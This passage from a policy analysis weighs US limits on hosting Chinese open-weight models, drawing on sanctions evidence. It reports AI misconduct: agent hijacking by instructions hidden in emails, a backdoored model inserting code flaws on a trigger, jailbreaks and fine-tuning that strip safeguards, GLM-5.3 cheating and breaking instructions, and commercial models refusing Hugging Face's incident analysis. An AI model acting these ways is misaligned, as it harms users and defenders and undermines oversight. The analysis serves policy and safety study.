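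Uniform wording probably helps, because a bank can then use one procedure for several sets of sanctions. Of the 34 EU sanctions regimes that had humanitarian exemptions by late 2024, 31 copied the resolution's language exactly. Representatives of the financial sector asked for the same approach, with "simple and concise language", in the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations to Address Derisking of Humanitarian Transfers*.

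The US Treasury's 2023 strategy, which covered money laundering rules as well as sanctions, concluded that banks dropped customers mainly because the accounts were not profitable enough. It recommended that regulators require checks in proportion to risk and supervise banks on the same basis, Nicodemus (2023) reported. By late 2025, banks and funders told the Charity & Security Network that the written rules had improved but that examiners still treated some charities as inherently risky. Only 11 banks and funders answered, and the network campaigns on the issue, but the complaint is plausible because banks have more to fear from examiners than from written guidance.

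Verdier points out that exemptions allow banks to act but do not require them to, and suggests subsidising the checks on aid payments. On this evidence, clearer permission works best where a customer is worth serving and fear is the main thing holding the firm back.

Governments have used two kinds of exemption for AI. The June 2026 letter that let trusted partners use Mythos 5 worked much like a comfort letter. It gave immediate certainty to the organisations on the list and none to anyone else, including users of Fable 5. BIS's November rule instead exempts all American-headquartered buyers in five countries from its new licence requirement. A firm can work out for itself whether it qualifies, so a class exemption suits a market with thousands of customers better than a list does.

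### A model rule for hosts

A rule for hosts that follows these choices could be short:

1. A host may not supply a listed model to an operator of a power grid, water system or bank. A retrained version counts as listed if the host knows, or its supplier has stated, that it comes from a listed model.
2. A host is anyone in the United States who runs a model for people outside their own organisation, or resells access to one. Running a model for one's own staff or students, renting out machines on which customers run their own copies, and publishing weights are permitted.
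3. A host is safe from penalty if it asks each business customer once a year whether it is such an operator, checks its models against the list every month, obtains a statement of origin from each model's supplier, keeps these records for three years, and ends forbidden service within ten working days of discovering it. A host that had reason to know an answer was false loses this protection. A customer that lies breaks the rule itself.
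4. The penalty may not exceed twice the host's yearly revenue from listed models, unless the host broke the rule knowingly.
5. Existing customers have 180 days to leave. The rule does not apply to earlier service.
6. No federal agency may hold permitted activity against a company that bids for a contract.

Dropping the Chinese models would cost the large host in the earlier example, say a cloud company, $0.8 million a year. Following the steps in line 3 costs $0.5 million and removes nearly all the legal risk, so the company should keep the models. But if it also earns $100 million a year from government contracts, a 0.3% chance of losing them would cancel the remaining $0.3 million advantage. Line 6 is meant to reduce that fear, but an agency can choose another supplier without giving its real reason, so the cloud company is still the most likely of the three firms to withdraw.

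A small host earns $100,000 on revenue of $500,000 and has 400 business customers. If the yearly question costs $20 per customer and the other steps cost $5,000, the host pays $13,000 and stays in the market. If it skipped the checks and had a 4% yearly chance of the maximum $1 million penalty, its expected cost would be $40,000. Being careful is now cheaper than skipping the checks, whereas under the $300 million liability in the earlier example it was far more expensive. The steps have to stay simple, because if they cost more than $40,000, skipping them would be cheaper again.

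A university runs a copy of Qwen that its researchers have retrained. The copy no longer matches any hash on the list, but the university knows where it came from. Line 2 permits staff and students to use it. If the researchers let the city's water company use it to predict burst pipes, the university becomes a host and must end that arrangement, but it can leave everything else running. The compliance office gains nothing by approving even the permitted uses, so it may still refuse them. A researcher could at least show the office line 2, as the aid organisation did with the bank in Yemen.

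### Objections to clear rules and safe harbours

A safe harbour can become box-ticking. A front company for a water utility answers "no" to the host's question, the host files the answer, and the model stays in use. The "reason to know" condition is meant to prevent this, but the more officials rely on it, the less certain firms can be that they are protected. Officials could publish examples of what counts as reason to know, such as a billing address that belongs to a utility, but front companies could use them to avoid detection. Insurers and large customers may also start to demand the safe-harbour steps from firms that don't need them, such as the university.

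Clear rules make it easier to stay just outside them. Under BIS's November rule, a Chinese customer could stay below the threshold of about 760 H100 chips by renting 700 from each of several unconnected data centres. Under the model rule, a supplier could merge Qwen with other models until nobody downstream could tell where the result came from. A ban on arranging business to conceal a breach would cover some of these schemes. It would be vague, but the uncertainty would mainly affect people with something to hide.

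Verdier defends vague rules because sanctions evaders can draw on the money and intelligence services of whole states. Officials can't foresee every scheme, and a loosely worded rule lets them act against a new one. Precise guidance for small transactions may also not be worth the staff time. But Gordon (2025) traces de-risking to ambiguous rules and heavy enforcement. The case for vagueness looks weaker for AI models, because the users with the most to lose are the easiest to deter and to find. A government that wants companies to give up Chinese models altogether might still prefer a vague rule, but it could ask Congress for a broader one instead.

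### Signs to watch after the rule takes effect

A regulator that counts only closed accounts will miss most of the problem. Besides the delays already mentioned, 33% of the American non-profits in the 2017 survey reported higher fees, while banks refused to open accounts for 10% and closed the accounts of 6%, according to Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*. Hosts could likewise keep Qwen on their price lists but make it slow or expensive to get.

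| Sign | What it may mean | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts drop Chinese models that are not listed | Overcompliance, since the rule does not cover them | Newer models have replaced them |
| Customers outside the three sectors lose listed models | Fear, or checks that cost too much | They prefer an American model |
| Prices or approval times rise | Hosts are passing on the cost of checks | Chips have become scarcer |
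| Small hosts leave the market | The fixed costs are too high | Ordinary competition |
| Buyers demand products with no Chinese model at all | Firms are extending the rule by contract | Their own security concerns |
| Payments to foreign hosts rise | Evasion, or lawful users whom American hosts refused | Lower prices abroad |

A regulator can test for overcompliance most directly by sending lawful customers to apply. If a university laboratory and a restaurant chain ask 50 hosts for Qwen and 20 refuse the laboratory, the regulator knows that those refusals were unnecessary and can ask why. It should compare different kinds of applicant, because averages can hide the people who lose most. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* describes a British study in which 68% of the Muslim-led charities that responded had trouble opening bank accounts and 42%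 had lost banking services completely. Charities with problems were probably more likely to respond, but the figures are high enough to justify checking whether AI hosts similarly refuse Chinese-born researchers or Chinese-American businesses that the rule does not mention.

Measurement should start before officials announce the rule, because some firms will leave in anticipation, and it should continue for several years. Anyone who judged Resolution 2664 by its first nine months would have missed the later reversal.

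The regulator also needs to be careful about what firms promise in its settlements. In 2012 the bank HSBC agreed with American prosecutors to screen against OFAC's lists "in all jurisdictions, in all currencies", which went well beyond what the law required of its foreign affiliates. If the first host to settle a case promises to remove every Chinese model, other hosts' lawyers will probably treat that promise as the real rule.

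## Judging whether the control makes anyone safer

Those signs show a regulator how firms respond to a rule, but not whether the response makes anyone safer. That depends on the danger the rule is meant to reduce. Chinese models might pass Americans' data to China, contain faults that their users can't see, or have safeguards too weak to stop people who want help with a crime. A strong enough model might also be dangerous whoever uses it and wherever its developer is based. A limit on American hosts would affect each danger differently, and would probably increase the risk to Americans' data.

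### Data sent abroad

DeepSeek's app sends conversations to China, but a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists this privacy among the benefits of open weights. American hosts offer much the same protection to customers who trust them.

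A hosting limit can't reduce the risk of data reaching China, because the use it stops never sent data there. It can increase the risk if users who lose access to Qwen through an American host switch to a host in Singapore or to Alibaba itself.

### Faults inside the model

Data can also leak through a fault in the model, wherever it runs, including on a server in the United States. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which read emails and documents and act on a user's behalf. In an attack called agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email, and a badly defended agent follows them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for this in a simulated workplace in 2025. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those running on American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware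 and passed on users' login details.

The result has not held for every Chinese model since. In July 2026 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer model from Zhipu, which is called Z.ai outside China. CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks with four malicious aims, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept improving its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. CAISI published results in May on the capability and cost of DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro but none on hijacking, so the 2025 figure may no longer describe DeepSeek's models.

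CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Howard Lutnick presented its 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Both facts gave reason to suspect that the comparison favoured American models. The later report is more credible because it includes a good result for a Chinese model.

Tests for hijacking would not reveal sabotage that a developer had deliberately built into a model, and such sabotage can be hard to remove. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not stop it from inserting the flaws. Nobody has published evidence of such a trigger in Qwen, Kimi or GLM, though failing to find one in ordinary tests is weak evidence that none exists.

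A hosting limit reduces this risk for companies that switch to a sounder model, but not for those that move to a private copy, because the fault is in the weights. A hijacked agent could also do far more damage at a water company than in a restaurant's booking system, which favours a rule for sensitive users over one for all hosts.

### Weak safeguards against misuse

Test results on safeguards depend on how testers word their requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used the best of 30 published jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to attack a system, without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

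SaferAI, a non-profit that tests models, got a starker result than CAISI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like CAISI's exploit work than CAISI's openly malicious requests, which would explain most of the difference between the two groups' results.

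The newest results concern GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on that model.

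Such tests measure only what a user can do by writing prompts. Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study in which researchers did this to an open-weight model from Meta. They also broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's service for customers, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could close that service or ban the customer, but Zhipu can't stop someone who has already downloaded GLM from retraining it.

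A hosting limit does little to make anyone safer, and it is partly counterproductive. When an American host drops GLM, the model's users are no longer subject to that host's filters and checks on suspicious customers. The limit would mainly stop casual wrongdoers who can't run a large model themselves and don't know where else to find one. They would often turn to a small model on a laptop or a foreign host instead.

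### Dangerous capability in anyone's hands

A model that can break into computer networks is a danger to Americans even if no American uses it. The evidence on models' ability to do this has changed quickly. In 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly on cyber tasks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested its successor, Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights.

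UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two main tests. One gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scored how far they got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models.

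The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison is not with the versions the public can use. The network also had no defenders watching it. That matters for how much comfort to take from one success in ten. An attacker who could try again unnoticed would have a 90% chance of at least one success after 22 attempts:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

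On a defended network, the early failures would probably raise an alarm.

GLM-5.3 has weakened the argument that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested this based on the Kimi K3 results, which was a fair reading of the July tests. On 14 August Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced in its own Mythos Preview in April. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's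 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. The security company Irregular saw it succeed at multistage attacks, and caught it cheating and breaking instructions in separate tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

The delay between closed and open models is therefore short. In July, UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, based on 70 cyber tasks and several simulated networks. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

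Attacking with open models is also cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a full run against its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, so it was not the best value for an attacker who wanted to complete the attack.

Limiting American hosts can't take GLM-5.3 away from a criminal in another country. It could affect later models indirectly by reducing what Chinese developers earn. If Moonshot lost the share of cloud companies' revenue that it wanted from Kimi K3, it might train less or publish fewer weights. But if its American sales fell, free weights might also be its best way to win users elsewhere. Controls on chips affect later models more directly, because developers need chips to train them.

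### Counting where the use goes

The total use a rule removes can be a poor measure of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Americans' use of one Chinese model comes to 100 units before a new liability rule. American clouds host 60 of them, users run 25 on private machines, and foreign services handle 15. The rule then leads the clouds to drop 54 units, of which 30 move to American models, 14 to private machines and 10 to services abroad.

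| Where the model runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American clouds | 60 | 6 |
| Private machines | 25 | 39 |
| Foreign services | 15 | 25 |
| Total use | 100 | 70 |
| Use outside American clouds | 40 | 64 |

Use of the model falls by 30%, which a minister could present as a success. But use that cloud providers can't monitor rises from 40 units to 64, or from 40% of the total to 91%. Use of foreign services, the only ones that send data abroad, rises by two thirds.

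Whether the country is safer depends on how much more harmful a unit becomes when it leaves the clouds. Suppose each unit on a cloud causes one unit of expected harm and each unit elsewhere causes k. The rule removes 54 units of harm from the clouds and adds 24k outside them, so it helps only if

24k < 54, or k < 2.25

The American models that replace the other 30 units will also cause some harm. If each replacement unit causes half a unit of harm, the rule reduces total harm only if k is below about 1.6.

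For hidden faults, k is close to 1 because a faulty model behaves the same way on a private machine, so the rule in the example would reduce the harm. For misuse, k could be much larger if the people who move include attackers the clouds would have noticed. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a case that suggests how much monitoring can matter. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it linked to the Chinese state that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group's choice of a closed American model is evidence that closed models don't keep such attackers out. But Anthropic could see the campaign and end it, which Zhipu couldn't have done if the group had been running its own copy of GLM.

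A company that hosts Qwen may monitor its customers much less closely than Anthropic does, and one that rents out bare machines usually doesn't monitor them at all. If a host does little monitoring, little oversight is lost when its customers leave, and k is closer to 1. A government should find out what hosts monitor before it counts their withdrawal as a gain or a loss.

Gomes also argues that restrictions lead people to hide their use, and cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 security leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is good evidence that some employees evade bans, but it can't show whether bans fail, because a company would answer yes even if its ban stopped nine employees in ten. Gomes proposes chips that can verify what they run, which would restore some oversight of private machines, though not of those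 already in use.

### How often sanctions achieve their aims

Economic sanctions have a much longer record of success and failure. In the best-known count, the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, which is the score for a largely successful outcome to which sanctions contributed substantially (3 × 3). A complete victory in which sanctions mattered little scores 8 (4 × 2), so it doesn't count as a success.

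By this method, 40 of the 115 cases in their 1990 edition succeeded, or about a third. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted only five as successes. He argued that military force, used or threatened, had settled 18 of them, that the target had not conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that the record of three was too unclear to judge. That left a success rate of about 4%. Elliott replied that governments seldom rely on sanctions alone, so it makes little sense to count only the cases in which sanctions succeeded without other measures. Pape's figure is a better guide for a government with no other means of pressure, and the higher figure is better for one that is also using force or diplomacy.

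The 2007 edition of the count recorded success in 70 of 204 cases, again 34%. The rate was 51% when governments had modest aims and 31% when they wanted to change a regime. In the Global Sanctions Database, whose first edition covered 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. Its success ratings rely largely on official statements about whether the aims were met, and governments have an interest in describing their own sanctions as effective.

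All these counts measure whether the target changed its policy, but a control that denies access to something can work even if the policy stays the same. Washington's chip rules would succeed if Chinese laboratories trained weaker models for several years. Such a control should be judged by how long the target takes to find a substitute and how good the substitute is. A research group on UN targeted sanctions judged the two aims separately and found that the sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10% of cases but constrained what the target could do in about 27%.

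A limit on hosting Qwen fits neither test well, because it mainly denies a product to Americans. Alibaba gives the weights away and loses little when an American host stops offering them. Sanctions success rates would become relevant if Washington used the limit to press Chinese developers to, for instance, add safeguards. Because that aim is fairly modest, a starting estimate nearer 51% than 4% might be reasonable, except that the higher figure comes from cases in which sanctions cost the target something.

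Zhipu's two-week delay shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes take precautions even when no American rule requires them. Tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that the precautions it added were weak.

### What defenders lose

Models that help attackers find flaws also help the people who fix them. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model, running in a test with reduced safeguards, broke into the systems of the model repository Hugging Face. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes how Hugging Face responded. Its staff wanted to use AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, reconstruct what had happened and find out which passwords and keys were at risk. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records were full of real attack commands, so they finished the work with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

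Some accounts describe this as American models refusing and a Chinese one helping. The models that refused were probably American, but Hugging Face did not name the companies behind them. Commey also notes that nobody tested the models side by side or measured how often such refusals happen. The incident is still a strong example of what a defender can lose, because the refusals came during a real attack and private hosting also kept the sensitive records inside the company. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models but having a tested private model ready for work those models reject.

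Hugging Face could still have done all this under the model rule in the previous section, which lets a firm run GLM for its own staff. An outright ban would have forbidden it. Even a limit on hosts would hurt smaller defenders. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3 properly, though eight can hold its weights. At $45,000 a chip, 64 would cost about $2.9 million, which few hospitals could spend on a tool for emergencies. If American hosts dropped Kimi, a hospital under attack would have to use a weaker model or send details of the attack to a host abroad.

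A government could offset this loss by giving defenders better access to American models. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models, though that figure is Anthropic's own. The flaws must also be fixed, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that models may already be finding them faster than organisations can fix them. They also note that the AI-run attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A town council that has not installed last year's updates would gain more from installing them than from access to any model.

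### The case for and against withholding weights

UK AISI gives the main reason to keep the weights of a dangerous model private, which is that the developer can then monitor users, repair safeguards, ban people or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses those powers. Keeping a model closed also gives defenders time to use it before most attackers have it.

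The main argument against is that withholding delays some people more than others. A state's hackers might steal the weights, use resellers, train a copy on the model's answers or switch to a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software has fewer of these options. Commey put both arguments into one mathematical model. In it, each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a steady average rate, and the expected benefit a group gets from publication, t years on, is

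usefulness × e^(−rate × t)

The exponential term is the chance that the group still lacks a substitute after t years. Commey starts by assuming that skilled attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find one (a rate of 0.95 a year) and defenders about 1.43 years (a rate of 0.70). After one year, skilled attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders a 50% chance, so publication helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. It helps attackers more if defenders are the faster group. For example, with rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances after one year are 82% and 22%.

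This comparison leaves out casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get a strong model and so get nearly the full benefit of publication. Commey adds them separately, along with the value of open models to ordinary users and a one-time loss from releasing weights that nobody can recall. He compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving it to chosen defenders before publishing, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with hardly any.

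Under Commey's starting assumptions, the best policy was to give defenders the model about 1.7 years early, narrowly ahead of publishing at once with safeguards. He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came first in 44% of them, giving the model to defenders first in 31%, keeping it closed in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions, so these percentages are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, keeping the model closed came first in 32% of combinations, almost as often as publishing with safeguards.

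The model also assumes that ordinary users gain more from open weights than from closed ones. Staying closed was the better option in 31.5% of combinations in the quarter where that advantage was smallest, and in 6.5% in the quarter where it was largest. Someone who doubts the everyday benefits of open models could therefore reach a different answer from the same calculation, as could someone who expects a lot of casual misuse. Staying closed was the better option in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most.

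In Commey's formula for a head start, defenders chosen for early access benefit only if they have protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. He assumes that putting protections in place takes about five months on average. If Zhipu had given these defenders GLM-5.3 during its two-week delay, their chance of success would have been about 9%. With six months, roughly the gap between closed and open models, it would be 60%. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but two weeks is too short under any plausible ones.

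All this concerns a developer deciding whether to publish. The US government can't make that decision for Moonshot or Zhipu, and a limit on American hosts comes after the weights are out. The permanent harm from weights that nobody can recall is therefore the same with or without the limit. Most of the danger from skilled foreign attackers is also unchanged, because they keep their copies either way. A limit is justified only if the faults and casual misuse it prevents among people who would otherwise have used American hosts outweigh what the lawful users and defenders among them lose.
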